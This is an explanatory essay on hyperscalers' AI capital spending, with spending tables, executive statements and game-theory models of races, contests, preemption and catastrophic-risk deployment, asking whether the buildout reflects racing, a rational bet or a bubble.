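# Capital spending and the compute buildout as evidence of an AI race

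## What the spending is and what would make it a race

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years. At the largest technology companies, those assets are now mainly chips, servers, and the buildings and power equipment they need, and most of the new ones are for artificial intelligence (AI). Amazon, Alphabet (the parent company of Google), Microsoft and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) together expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion on capex in 2026, nearly twice their 2025 total. Companies that run data centres on this scale are called hyperscalers. Some counts include a fifth, the software and cloud company Oracle.

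People disagree about what drives the spending, though hardly anyone disputes its size. One reading is that the companies are in a race, and each builds because the others are building. Another is that each is making a sensible investment in a valuable technology and would make it even without rivals. Sceptics think the spending is a bubble. The answer matters to anyone who wants AI development to slow down. Companies that build only out of fear of each other might welcome a limit that applied to all of them, while companies that expect to profit from every new data centre would have reason to resist one. The same question applies to governments, which now have their own programmes to acquire compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI models.

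### The totals

The figures for 2022 to 2025 in the table below come from *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026), which compiled them from company filings and earnings disclosures. The paper also includes forecasts for 2026 as they stood in June, when it was written. The last column gives the four largest spenders' guidance (a company's published forecast of its own spending) as of October 2026, from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four-company row is the sum of the companies' own rows.

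| $ billion | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, forecast as of June | 2026, guidance as of October |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 64 | 53 | 83 | 132 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31 | 32 | 53 | 91 | 180 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 24 | 28 | 44 | 65 | 175 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135 | 135–145 |
| Oracle | 5 | 9 | 7 | 21 | 65 | – |
| Four companies, without Oracle | 150 | 141 | 219 | 360 | 690 | 720–740 |
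| Five companies | 155 | 150 | 226 | 381 | 755 | – |
| Five companies, share of US GDP | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.4% | – |

The five companies' spending was flat at about $150 billion in 2022 and 2023. It rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, and the June forecasts put the rise for 2026 at 98 percent. Relative to the American economy it went from 0.6 percent of GDP to a forecast 2.4 percent in four years. For comparison, Wachter and Wachter put the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s at about 1.5 percent. The ratio is a rough one, since the companies build all over the world and the denominator is American output alone. (The paper has no share for 2023; the 0.5 percent assumes GDP of about $27.7 trillion.)

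Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its $65 billion for 2025 leaves out the last six months of the calendar year, when spending grew fast. That probably makes the 2025 totals a little too low and the increase to 2026 a little too large. Fitzgerald's own figures imply about $250 billion for the four companies in calendar 2024, against $219 billion in the table. Differences in financial years and in the treatment of leases probably account for most of the gap.

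In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent over $210 billion by Fitzgerald's count, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon spent $78.7 billion, Alphabet $51.4 billion and Meta $34.9 billion, which leaves about $45 billion for Microsoft. The total for the first nine months passed $515 billion. To land inside the guidance range for the year, the four need to spend roughly another $205 billion to $225 billion by the end of December, about as much as in the record third quarter.

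These numbers match the companies' own releases, apart from small differences in definition. Alphabet reported $51.355 billion for the quarter, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). *Amazon sinks as AI spending eclipses fastest cloud growth in five years* (2026) gives $77.26 billion for Amazon, slightly below the $78.7 billion above, which includes finance leases.

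Amazon's annual figures allow a further check. Amazon (2026) reported that its operations brought in $168.3 billion of cash over the twelve months to September, and that its free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital expenditure) was minus $42.4 billion. Its net capital expenditure was therefore $210.7 billion. The same calculation gives $115.9 billion for the previous twelve months. The increase of $94.8 billion matches the one that Amazon states in its release and attributes primarily to AI.

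The companies have so far given no figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, expects to spend "meaningfully more" than in 2026, and Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. Wachter and Wachter estimate from disclosed contracts and leases that the five companies will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027.

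### What capex includes and what it misses

Total capex is too broad a measure of AI investment in some ways and too narrow in others. Amazon is the clearest case of breadth, because it also builds warehouses and delivery depots. Of its $78.7 billion in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business. That is 65 percent. (Fitzgerald writes 73 percent, which does not fit his own figures.)

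Even the AWS portion buys ordinary computing as well as AI. The big cloud companies do not separate AI from traditional services when they report revenue and profit, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). The three Bank of Italy economists judged in January that traditional services probably still brought in most cloud revenue. Jassy has said that most of Amazon's $220 billion will go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*, but "most" could mean anything from just over half to nearly all. A crude estimate assumes that without an AI boom the five companies would have kept spending about $150 billion a year, as they did in 2022 and 2023. On that assumption, the boom accounts for about $230 billion of their spending in 2025 and about $600 billion of the $755 billion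 forecast for 2026.

Capex is also an imperfect measure of compute, because a company that pays more for the same memory reports higher spending without getting more compute. Amazon raised its 2026 capex forecast from $200 billion to $220 billion in July, and Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Drops 7% As AI Spending Soars Past Expectations* attributes the increase to constraints on the supply of memory chips. In the spring, Techzine's *Quarterly results* reported a record margin of 72 percent at Samsung, a major maker of those chips.

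Accounting differences also make capex figures harder to compare. A finance lease is a long rental that accounting rules treat much like a purchase on credit. Meta counts the principal it repays on these leases as capex, while Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle report only the cash they pay for property and equipment. A change in accounting method can also shift a company's forecast. In the spring, Techzine put Microsoft's expected 2026 capex at $190 billion. By July the figure was $175 billion, but NDTV Profit reported that Microsoft had affirmed its forecast apart from the effect of an accounting change. The accounting change probably explains the $15 billion difference, which would mean that Microsoft had not cut its planned purchases.

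Computing capacity that a hyperscaler rents may not appear in its capex at all. Companies such as CoreWeave, Crusoe, IREN and Lambda, known in the industry as neoclouds, own data centres and sell computing as a service. A hyperscaler that buys from them records an operating expense, and the capex appears in the neocloud's accounts. Wachter and Wachter put the combined capex of those four and xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded, at $17 billion in 2024 and $38 billion in 2025, in addition to the totals in the table.

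The omission is probably larger now. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $60.1 billion of data-centre products to hyperscalers in the quarter ending 25 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). It sold another $47.5 billion to AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other enterprises. Sales to this second group almost tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by 71 percent. Part-owning a project, like renting, also keeps some of the spending out of a company's own accounts. Meta has agreed to put up 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will pay to lease them from 2028 and 2029. For now, the other $33 billion or so of construction for Meta's use is recorded in other parties' accounts.

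The companies have also committed to future purchases and leases. At the end of September Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, more than four times its expected capex for the whole of 2026, and a further $152 billion of other obligations, mostly or partly leases that had not yet begun. Microsoft's commitments under such leases grew from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, according to Wachter and Wachter. Totals across companies are less certain. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit's report *Yapay zekâ yatırımları teknoloji devlerini fiziksel varlık yarışına soktu* gives about $2.3 trillion of off-balance-sheet obligations for the four companies at the end of June, but also gives a separate count of about $1.65 trillion for five companies including Oracle. Since the five companies include the four, the two counts must differ in date or in what they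 include.

Adding these commitments to capex would count some servers twice, because part of the money will become capex in later years, when the companies take delivery. Another part will never become capex. Alphabet's agreements, for example, also cover energy, which is a running cost, and inventory, some of which supports its sales of AI hardware to customers. The commitments do show how far ahead the companies have bound themselves to spend. A company that has signed for years of chips has less room to slow down if its rivals do, whatever its reason for signing.

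Alphabet reports its capital spending in unusual detail. In the third quarter, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went on servers and networking equipment, which generally have useful lives of six years. The other 35 percent went on data centres, with useful lives of seven to forty years. Alphabet therefore has until about 2032 to recover the cost of a server it buys in 2026. It has longer to recover the cost of a data centre if demand comes late, but most of the spending is on servers and networking equipment.

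### Training, inference and scaling

The machines do two main kinds of AI work, training and inference. In training, a developer runs large amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. In inference, the trained model runs to answer users. Training costs money before the model has earned anything, while inference grows with use and often brings in revenue. Developers can rent the machines for both. Carpinelli and colleagues describe several leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, that buy computing from cloud companies and have no large data centres of their own. A cloud company such as Amazon could therefore, in principle, build data centres for customers who are racing each other without being in a race itself.

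Developers want ever more compute for training because models improve predictably as training compute grows, a pattern they call scaling. It is usually expressed as a power law in which L, a model's error when predicting text it has not seen before, falls roughly in proportion to C^(−b), where C is the compute used to train the model and b is a small positive number. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11 percent, and another 11 percent cut takes ten times as much again. Steady progress through scaling therefore requires budgets that keep multiplying. This gives a developer a reason to want a hundred times the compute, but the rule predicts only error, not what anyone will pay for the resulting model, so it does not show whether the purchase would be profitable.

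### When an investment pays, and what a rival does to the sum

The standard test of whether a purchase pays is its net present value (NPV): the income that the investor expects from it, discounted to today, minus its cost. Discounting reflects the fact that a dollar next year is worth less than a dollar now, because the investor could have put today's dollar to work elsewhere. For a cost I, a yearly income Y over n years and a required return r, the formula is

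NPV = Y/(1 + r) + Y/(1 + r)² + … + Y/(1 + r)ⁿ − I.

Suppose a company can spend $100 million on servers that will bring in $45 million a year, after running costs, for three years, and it requires a return of 10 percent. The first year's income is worth $40.9 million today, the second year's $37.2 million and the third year's $33.8 million, for a total of $111.9 million. The net present value (NPV) is $11.9 million, so the company should buy. If the servers brought in only $38 million a year, the income would be worth $94.5 million and the NPV would be minus $5.5 million. A drop of about a sixth in expected income would turn a good investment into a bad one, and nobody can forecast the income from AI that accurately.

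A rival can give the company a reason to build even the weaker project, which brings in $38 million a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that income is the same whatever the rival does. But the company expects that if only the rival builds, it will lose existing customers whose business is worth $20 million today. It would lose $5.5 million by building and $20 million by not building, so it builds. If something reliably stopped the rival from building, those customers would no longer be at risk, and the company would keep its $100 million instead of building.

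### Racing as a counterfactual

A company is racing, as the term is used here, if it spends more, or sooner, because it expects its rivals to spend than it would if they were bound to hold back. Suppose a company with a budget of $200 billion would cut it to $150 billion if its rivals were bound to spend less. Racing then accounts for $50 billion, a quarter of the budget, and the remaining $150 billion has some other cause. Whether the spending is a race is therefore partly a question of how much of it is due to racing.

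The restraint on the rivals has to be binding, because a company that merely hoped for restraint would still fear being the only one to hold back. The words "or sooner" cover preemption, which is investing early to secure an advantage before a rival can. For example, a company that would otherwise build a data centre in 2029 might build it in 2026 to get the chips and the grid connection first. Its total spending over the decade would look the same, but its spending in 2026 would be partly a product of the race.

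Fierce competition is not enough to pass this test. Two companies may raise their budgets in the same month because both have seen the same surge in orders, and each would have done so alone. A rival's spending can even lead a company to spend less. If everyone else is filling the market with cheap computing, a new data centre earns less, and a prudent company might build fewer of them. It would then build more if its rivals had to stop. For each company, one has to find out whether rivals' spending does more to raise or to lower its own. Nobody can observe this directly, because nobody has yet placed a binding limit on Amazon's rivals, for example, and watched how Amazon responded.

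The spending is part of a race if the companies would spend less were their rivals bound to hold back. It is a rational bet if the expected value of AI would justify it even if no rival were spending. It is a bubble if mistaken expectations or easy finance sustain it.

The servers in the example fit any of them. If the company has good reason to expect $45 million a year, they are a rational bet. If it expects $38 million and has $20 million of existing business under threat, they are a move in a race. If it expects $45 million a year but gets $30 million, the income is worth only $74.6 million and the company has lost $25.4 million on a mistaken forecast, as it would in a bubble. The accounts show $100 million of capex in every case. Any of these cases, repeated across the industry, would produce a curve that climbs steeply after 2023, so an observer cannot tell from the curve alone which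 one produced it.

The same difficulty affects attempts to infer the companies' beliefs from their budgets. Wachter and Wachter assume that the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, and calculate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 to justify the investment they project for 2027. They call the assumption conservative, since a company that expected to do better than break even would have to believe in a larger rise. That is right for an investor with no existing business to protect. But a company whose existing business is under threat will accept projects that would lose money by themselves, so it can set the same budget while expecting less from AI. If racing accounts for much of the spending, the factor of 2.7 overstates the rise the companies expect.

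The explanations can also all be true at once. A company with a budget of $200 billion might have a sound case for $120 billion of it, add $50 billion for fear of a rival, and add the last $30 billion because it overestimated demand. The causes can strengthen one another. As AI looks more valuable, a company has more to lose by coming second, and if it hurries, it has less time to check its demand forecast. Telling the causes apart requires other kinds of evidence, such as whether revenue covers the cost, whether one company's plans change when another's do, what the machines are used for, and how governments behave when they are the ones paying.

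## The case that the spending shows a race

The simplest argument that the companies are racing is a thought experiment by David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. In *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, a Sequoia essay he also posted on his own site on 13 August 2024, Cahn asks the reader to imagine owning the only AI company in the world and knowing for certain that AI will be as transformational as the internet. He thinks such a company would build slowly. It would wait for some revenue from AI, see how liquid cooling worked in practice and adjust its designs. It would put power plants in the right places and data centres near fibre-optic cables. It would not commit to several years of capital spending at once, because models keep changing and the data centres have to change with them.

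The owner in this story has no doubts about AI but still builds slowly. Cahn concludes that the dispute over capex is about speed rather than size. Someone can believe AI will eventually justify every data centre now under construction and still think companies are building them years too early. Strong belief in AI may even be a reason for patience, since the faster models improve, the sooner a data centre designed for today's models goes out of date. Some industry experts told Cahn's firm that nobody would train a leading model in the same data centre twice, because by the end of the first training run its chips would be old and rivals would have larger clusters.

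Cahn attributes much of the hurry to rivalry. Microsoft, Amazon and Google compete for a cloud market that he put at $250 billion, and AI could either enlarge that business or take it away. When one of them raises its spending, the others have a reason to follow. Suitable land, electrical power and construction labour are also scarce, so a company that waits to take a site may lose it to a competitor. Smaller companies have even more reason to hurry, because the largest ones could also buy up the diesel generators and cooling systems.

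The bottlenecks continued in 2026. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called it the year of the supply crunch, with memory chips and power among the constraints. The companies have also done what Cahn's patient owner would avoid. Alphabet, for example, has $924 billion of purchase commitments. But a company with years of signed customer orders would also want to secure its supplies, so the commitments are consistent with the thought experiment but don't confirm it.

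Another weakness of the thought experiment is that delay costs money even without a rival. If waiting a year would save the owner $20 million through a better design, but the finished data centre would earn $30 million in that year, the owner should build now. Cahn's answer therefore depends on early income being small compared with the cost of early mistakes, which was easier to believe in 2024 than after two years of fast growth in cloud revenue. A monopolist may also build slowly to keep computing scarce and its price high, rather than out of prudence.

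### What executives have said

Several of the people who set these budgets have explained them in public. On Alphabet's earnings call in July 2024, Barclays analyst Ross Sandler asked whether the hyperscalers might be overbuilt by the following year. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, answered that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting for us", according to the company's transcript, *2024 Q2 Earnings Call* (2024). He said that failing to invest "to be at the front" had a much worse downside, and that surplus infrastructure would still be useful because it lasts a long time and Alphabet can use it across its products.

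That last argument would hold even if Alphabet had no rivals, because overbuilding costs less when Alphabet can use the spare servers for Search or YouTube. The remark about being at the front does suggest competition, but it doesn't show how much Alphabet would spend if the others stopped. Two years later, in *Q2 2026 earnings call* (Pichai, 2026), Pichai emphasized customer demand. He reported that cloud revenue had grown by 82 percent and credited strong demand for AI infrastructure and services.

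Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came closer to describing a race in a podcast interview with the journalist Alex Heath, which the archive record dates to 18 September 2025 (Zuckerberg and Heath, 2025, *Why Mark Zuckerberg is hyped on Meta's new glasses and superintelligence*). He said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate but that the risk of building too slowly was higher (quoted in Molla, *Zuckerberg*). $200 billion is almost three times Meta's capex in 2025. He argued that if superintelligence (AI that outperforms human intelligence) is possible in three years and a company has built on the assumption that it will take five, the company is "out of position" for the most important technology in history (Lazarus, 2025, *It's not just Sam Altman warning about an AI bubble*). On the earnings call for the third quarter of 2025, he told investors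 that the right strategy was to "aggressively front-load building capacity" and be ready for the most optimistic cases (Meta, 2025).

Suppose Meta gives the three-year case a one in five chance, and building for it wastes $200 billion if the case is wrong. The expected waste is 80 percent of $200 billion, or $160 billion. Building early is then worthwhile if being late would cost Meta more than $800 billion, since a fifth of $800 billion is $160 billion. That loss could include two years of income from superintelligence, which Meta would miss even if it had no competitors. Meta might also lose users and advertisers to a company that was ready. Only the loss to competitors is a reason to race, and Zuckerberg did not say how much of the total it makes up.

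The most extreme remark is attributed to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. *Ultimately, the People Who Benefit Most From the Technological Revolution*, an undated summary on the news aggregator Ground News, reports that he said he would rather go bankrupt than lose this race. It gives no occasion or witness. If Page said this and meant it, expected income could not explain his position, because a bankrupt company would not collect that income. But the remark is second-hand and its wording is unreliable, so it deserves little weight.

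Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has expressed the opposite fear, that of overspending. In February 2026 he said on a podcast that if he bought enough computing for $1 trillion of revenue and only $800 billion arrived, nothing could save him from bankruptcy, according to the blog post *AI Capex Arms Race*. So at least one leading developer is holding back, even though its rivals are not. Anthropic has less cash flow than Alphabet or Amazon, which may explain its caution better than any difference in how the companies see the race.

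Statements like these can show that executives see the two possible errors as unequal and expect investors to accept this as a justification, but not how much a company would spend if its rivals were bound to hold back, because nearly all of them leave that question out. The one exception concerns the development of AI rather than capex. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He said "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports the exchange and infers that each firm would like to slow down only if its rivals do the same. This is the right kind of evidence because the question was about the counterfactual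 itself, but no one could hold either man to his answer.

### Two companies and a dilemma

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, shows how such a situation can arise among companies that all calculate correctly. Suppose companies A and B each choose either to build a large set of data centres or to hold back. The table gives their profits in billions of dollars, with company A's first.

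| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 2, 12 |
| **A builds** | 12, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A earns 12 by building and 10 by holding back. If B builds, A earns 6 by building and 2 by holding back. A does better by building in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both build and earn 6 each, although each would have earned 10 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. A promise of restraint would not help unless someone enforced it, since each company would gain 2 by breaking it.

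This standard picture of an arms race does not quite match the definition of racing used here. Company A would build even if B were bound to hold back, because building would earn it 12 and restraint only 10, so fear of B is not what makes it build. Suppose a lone builder earned 9 instead of 12, perhaps because customers were not ready for so much new computing. A would then prefer to restrain if B did, since that would earn it 10, but would still build if B built, since 6 is more than 2. A company that builds under these payoffs does so only because it expects the other to build, which is racing in the strict sense. This kind of race is also easier to stop, because each company needs only good reason to believe that the other will hold back.

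The two versions call for different policies, but in both the companies end up with 6 when they could have had 10, and they would gain from a limit that applied to everyone. Hassabis's answer fits the second version better. Amodei's worry about enforcement would apply to either.

### A contest that everyone expects to profit from

Real companies choose how much to spend, and there are more than two of them. In a simple model of this, named after the economist Gordon Tullock, several contestants spend money to win one prize, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. A company that spends $30 billion out of a total of $120 billion has a one in four chance. The losers do not get their money back.

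Let the prize be worth V, let one company spend x, and let its rivals spend Y between them. The company's expected profit is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

It should keep spending until another dollar adds exactly a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1. If there are n equal companies, Y is (n − 1)x, and solving for x gives

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Together the companies spend (n − 1)/n of the prize V, and each expects a profit of V/n². The next table shows these amounts for a prize of $160 billion.

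| Companies | Each spends ($ billion) | All spend ($ billion) | Share of prize spent | Expected profit of each ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 1/2 | 40 |
| 4 | 30 | 120 | 3/4 | 10 |
| 8 | 17.5 | 140 | 7/8 | 2.5 |

Four companies together spend $120 billion, three quarters of the prize, and each still expects a profit of $10 billion, one sixteenth of the prize. None is making a mistake or spending more than it expects to get back. If they had agreed to spend $1 billion each, their chances of winning would have been the same and each would have expected a profit of $39 billion, so the other $116 billion was spent only to keep up with one another.

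So healthy expected profits are no evidence against a race, and losses would not settle whether there is one either. If one company takes the whole prize, the other three each write off $30 billion. From outside, that looks like a bubble, even though every company's forecast was right on average.

In this contest, partial restraint by some companies can also lead the rest to spend more, even though nearly all the spending exists because of rivalry. With four companies, each spends $30 billion and faces $90 billion of rival spending. Suppose a regulator forced three of them down to $45 billion in total. The fourth company's best response would be to raise its own spending to about $40 billion, because each dollar would now add more to its chance of winning. It would spend less than $30 billion only if its rivals were held below $10 billion in total. This complicates any test that looks for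 companies raising and cutting their budgets together.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the prize is fixed. Spending in a Tullock contest only moves the prize from one company to another, but a data centre also produces something that customers pay for. The more valuable that output is, the less of the spending the contest explains.

### Building before a rival does

Cahn's argument was about speed, but neither model so far includes timing. A company also has to decide whether to build now or wait until it knows more. Suppose a data centre costs $100 million and is equally likely to be worth $160 million, if demand proves strong, or $60 million, if demand proves weak. Its expected value is $110 million, so building today has a net present value of $10 million.

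If the company waits a year, it will know whether demand is strong, and it will build only if it is, for a gain of $60 million. With a one-half chance of strong demand, the expected gain is $30 million, or $27.3 million after discounting by a year at 10 percent. Building now is profitable, but waiting is worth almost three times as much. Economists call the right to invest later a real option, which has a value of its own that the company gives up by investing today.

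A rival can destroy that value. If the company thinks a competitor may take the site and the customers during the year, it has to multiply the $27.3 million by the chance that they will still be available. Once the chance of losing them exceeds about 63 percent, waiting is worth less than $10 million, so the company preempts its rival by building at once. It spends sooner, and also more on average, because half the time a company that waited would have learned that demand was weak and never built. The purchase still has a positive net present value when the company makes it.

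*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) summarises two older results on the opposing forces. In the kind of race that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole analysed in 1985, the threat of preemption leads each firm to move earlier than it would like, until going first is worth no more than going second. Helen Weeds showed in 2002 that enough uncertainty can reverse this, because both firms may hold off when the value of waiting is high. Uncertainty has the same effect in the data-centre example. If the possible values are $210 million and $10 million, the average is still $110 million, but waiting is now worth $50 million, and the chance of losing out must exceed 80 percent before the company builds at once.

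Demand for AI several years ahead is very uncertain, so Weeds's result might lead one to expect the hyperscalers to delay much of their building. They are delaying very little. Perhaps they think that a late entrant would find the sites, chips and customers gone, which would make this a race. Or perhaps they are much surer of demand than outsiders are and see little to learn by waiting. Either belief would lead them to build rapidly. The preemption argument is strongest for grid connections and land, which a rival can take for decades. It is weaker for servers, because a company can buy better ones next year, and most of Alphabet's technical spending goes to servers and networking equipment.

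### Racing at a loss

In the example above, the company builds early but still expects to gain. David Tan describes a harsher case, in which rivals go ahead with a project whose net present value is negative. His subject is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can perform all human cognitive tasks, and his two players could be companies or states. One of them, the leader, deploys AGI first at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and worth V, of which the other player, the follower, gets a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their payoffs are

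Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following, and the size of the disaster has no effect on the choice. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. A player prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), but leading has a positive net present value only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Between these thresholds, in what Tan calls the suicide region, players deploy at an expected loss because following would be worse.

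Suppose deployment costs 100, the chance of safety is 80 percent, each player would lose 200 in a catastrophe, and the follower gets nothing. A player then prefers leading to following when V is above 125, although leading brings an expected gain only when V is above 175. If V is 150, the leader expects 120 − 40 − 100, a loss of 20, while the follower expects a loss of 40, so each tries to lead. Both would have zero if neither deployed, but Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating. He cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the stage before a race begins, when players can still choose to cooperate. In that model, a large enough risk of catastrophe makes restraint stable.

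How far this applies to data centres depends on two assumptions. The first is that the winner takes all. In the example, the suicide region disappears if the follower can expect more than about 22 percent of the market, because coming second is no longer so bad. Three large companies have shared the cloud market for years, and a customer who can't get enough computing from Amazon can try Microsoft. The second assumption is a shared catastrophe. If D is zero, Tan's equations leave no suicide region, whatever the follower's share, so in his model commercial rivalry over a new market is not enough to make anyone invest at a loss.

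In Tan's model, the catastrophe makes standing aside worse than taking a loss. In ordinary business, a threat to existing customers can have the same effect, as in the earlier example of the servers that lost $5.5 million. The cloud companies have a large business to defend, as Cahn remarks, and this is therefore a better reason to expect them to invest at a loss than anything in the theory of AGI races.

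### How far and how fast rivals go

*Racing to Ruin*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models how far two competing firms take a dangerous technology before they stop. The firms develop at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The monthly risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits rises with the more advanced firm's level of technology. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if each firm sees at once when the other stops, the final level of technology lies between the level where a monopolist would stop and the level where a firm would stop if it always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to quit.

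At either limit, the firm stops when the percentage gain in profit from another month of development equals the monthly risk of disaster. Suppose, for example, that the risk is 1 percent a month after one month of development, 2 percent after two, and so on. Suppose also that two firms with a and b months of development split a fixed market in the ratio e^(0.2a) to e^(0.2b). When the firms are level in development, another month raises a firm's profit by 10 percent, so the upper limit is ten months. A firm whose rival never started stops after about five months, when it has three quarters of the market and little left to gain. With these numbers, competition could take the technology up to twice as far as a monopolist would.

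The gap depends entirely on how a firm's profit responds to its own progress and its rival's. If another month raised a firm's profit by 10 percent regardless of its rival's position, both limits would be ten months, and two competitors would stop where a monopolist does. Under these conditions, competition therefore pushes the technology further only if a rival's progress increases the percentage gain in profit from a firm's own next step.

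The result also depends on each firm seeing what the other does. If a firm learns too slowly that its rival has stopped, there are equilibria (outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone) where both continue until disaster. Companies publish their capital spending every quarter, so restraint in building is easier to observe than restraint in research.

A companion paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms speed up, slow down and pause at will while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the risk of disaster is low, both firms racing is an equilibrium and pacing is not. At intermediate risk both are equilibria, and at high risk only pacing is. This seems to contradict Tan, in whose model a larger catastrophe deters nobody, but the models differ in what a player expects restraint to achieve. Tan's player compares being first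 with being second in a race that will finish anyway, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms know that a pause by one may lead the other to pause too.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers three AI laboratories during a "takeoff period", from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months. They take 69 months under a common rule that sets the same research effort for all three, in their joint interest. The rule also lowers the share of computing that goes to research from 50 percent to 0.06 percent, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 6 percent.

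Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories devote half their computing to research, so these figures do not measure how much racing speeds up AI development. He then calculated how strongly the prize for arriving early must attract laboratories for that half to be their best choice. In his model, a laboratory weighs each month it saves against the extra danger. At a research share of 50 percent, the gain from saving a month must be worth 8.3 percent a month to justify the danger. Gan attributes 0.75 percentage points of this to impatience and to each laboratory counting only a third of the risk it creates, and the remaining 7.5 or so to the race.

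The contest is strong because Gan set its strength to fill the gap. If he had assumed a research share of 0.33 percent, the same calculation would have given a strength of zero. Because the model assumes a race, it cannot be used to detect one. Gan acknowledges this and calls the numbers a scenario. He does show that if laboratories put half their computing into research under such danger, neither impatience nor disregard for the risk to others would explain it alone. The result is also sensitive to the fitted strength. If the contest were half as strong, the racing laboratories would take 29 months instead of 18.

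These models also differ from the data-centre boom in that none of them lets a company decide how many chips to buy. Gan assumes that the laboratories' computing doubles every six months whatever they do, and lets them choose only how to use it. Fudenberg and Koh's firms pay nothing directly to develop the technology, and in Tan's model the cost of deployment is fixed. The models explain why developers might want more computing sooner than their rivals, which could become a reason for capex, but none of them predicts a large capex budget.

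### Would a cartel not spend less too?

All these arguments compare what rivals do with what they would do if they could all be held back together. An economist might object that, by this comparison, ordinary competition would also count as a race. Companies in almost any industry would earn more if they agreed to build fewer factories, because capacity would be scarcer and prices higher. Such an agreement is called a cartel and is usually illegal. If four airlines buy more planes than a cartel would have allowed, most people would say that competition is working.

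The payoff table leaves out customers. When both companies build, they earn 12 together instead of 20, a loss of 8. But twice as much computing comes onto the market, and it probably gets cheaper. If the lower prices and better service are worth more than 8 to customers, society gains even though the companies earn less. Cahn expects something similar. He argues that competition between Microsoft, Amazon and Google should hold down what developers pay to use AI models, and that the infrastructure companies are in effect subsidising the start-ups that build on them.

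The same goes for Gan's 69 months, the pace that gives the three laboratories the highest joint payoff. Gan leaves out customers' gains from faster progress, which would favour a faster pace, and the harm a catastrophe would do to people outside the laboratories, which would favour a slower one. The best pace for society could therefore be faster or slower than that.

The objection succeeds against anyone who treats spending above the joint-profit level as waste. It does not show that there is no race, because the definition of racing does not require waste. The objection is also stronger for some kinds of spending than for others. Customers benefit when a data centre opens early and runs full, but when two hyperscalers bid up the price of the same memory chips, only the chipmaker gains. A data centre that opens two years before anyone needs it may be obsolete before it can lower prices.

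The objection also affects how to interpret the industry's calls for restraint. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to slow AI development, and Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon supported him. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warned government intervention might mainly protect the profits of established firms. Companies frightened by the race they are in would welcome a common limit, but so would companies that wanted a legal cartel. A limit on dangerous research would be harder to explain as a cartel than a limit on new data centres, because restricting data centres would keep the price of computing up.

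## The case that the spending is a rational bet on AI

A rational bet has to be worth making even without rivals. Outsiders don't know what the companies expect AI to earn, but an economist who assumes that they invest sensibly can infer the gains they expect from their budgets. Wachter and Wachter do this in a working paper that has not gone through peer review.

### From budgets to expected gains

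The paper assumes that companies maximise their value and so keep buying machines until the last dollar invested has a net present value of zero, the point at which another dollar's worth would earn no more than it costs. If a company suddenly buys many more machines, it must think that machines have become more productive.

To put a number on this, Wachter and Wachter divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's yearly output Y depends on its capital K (the machines and buildings it owns) and its productivity z:

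Y = z^(1−α) · K^α.

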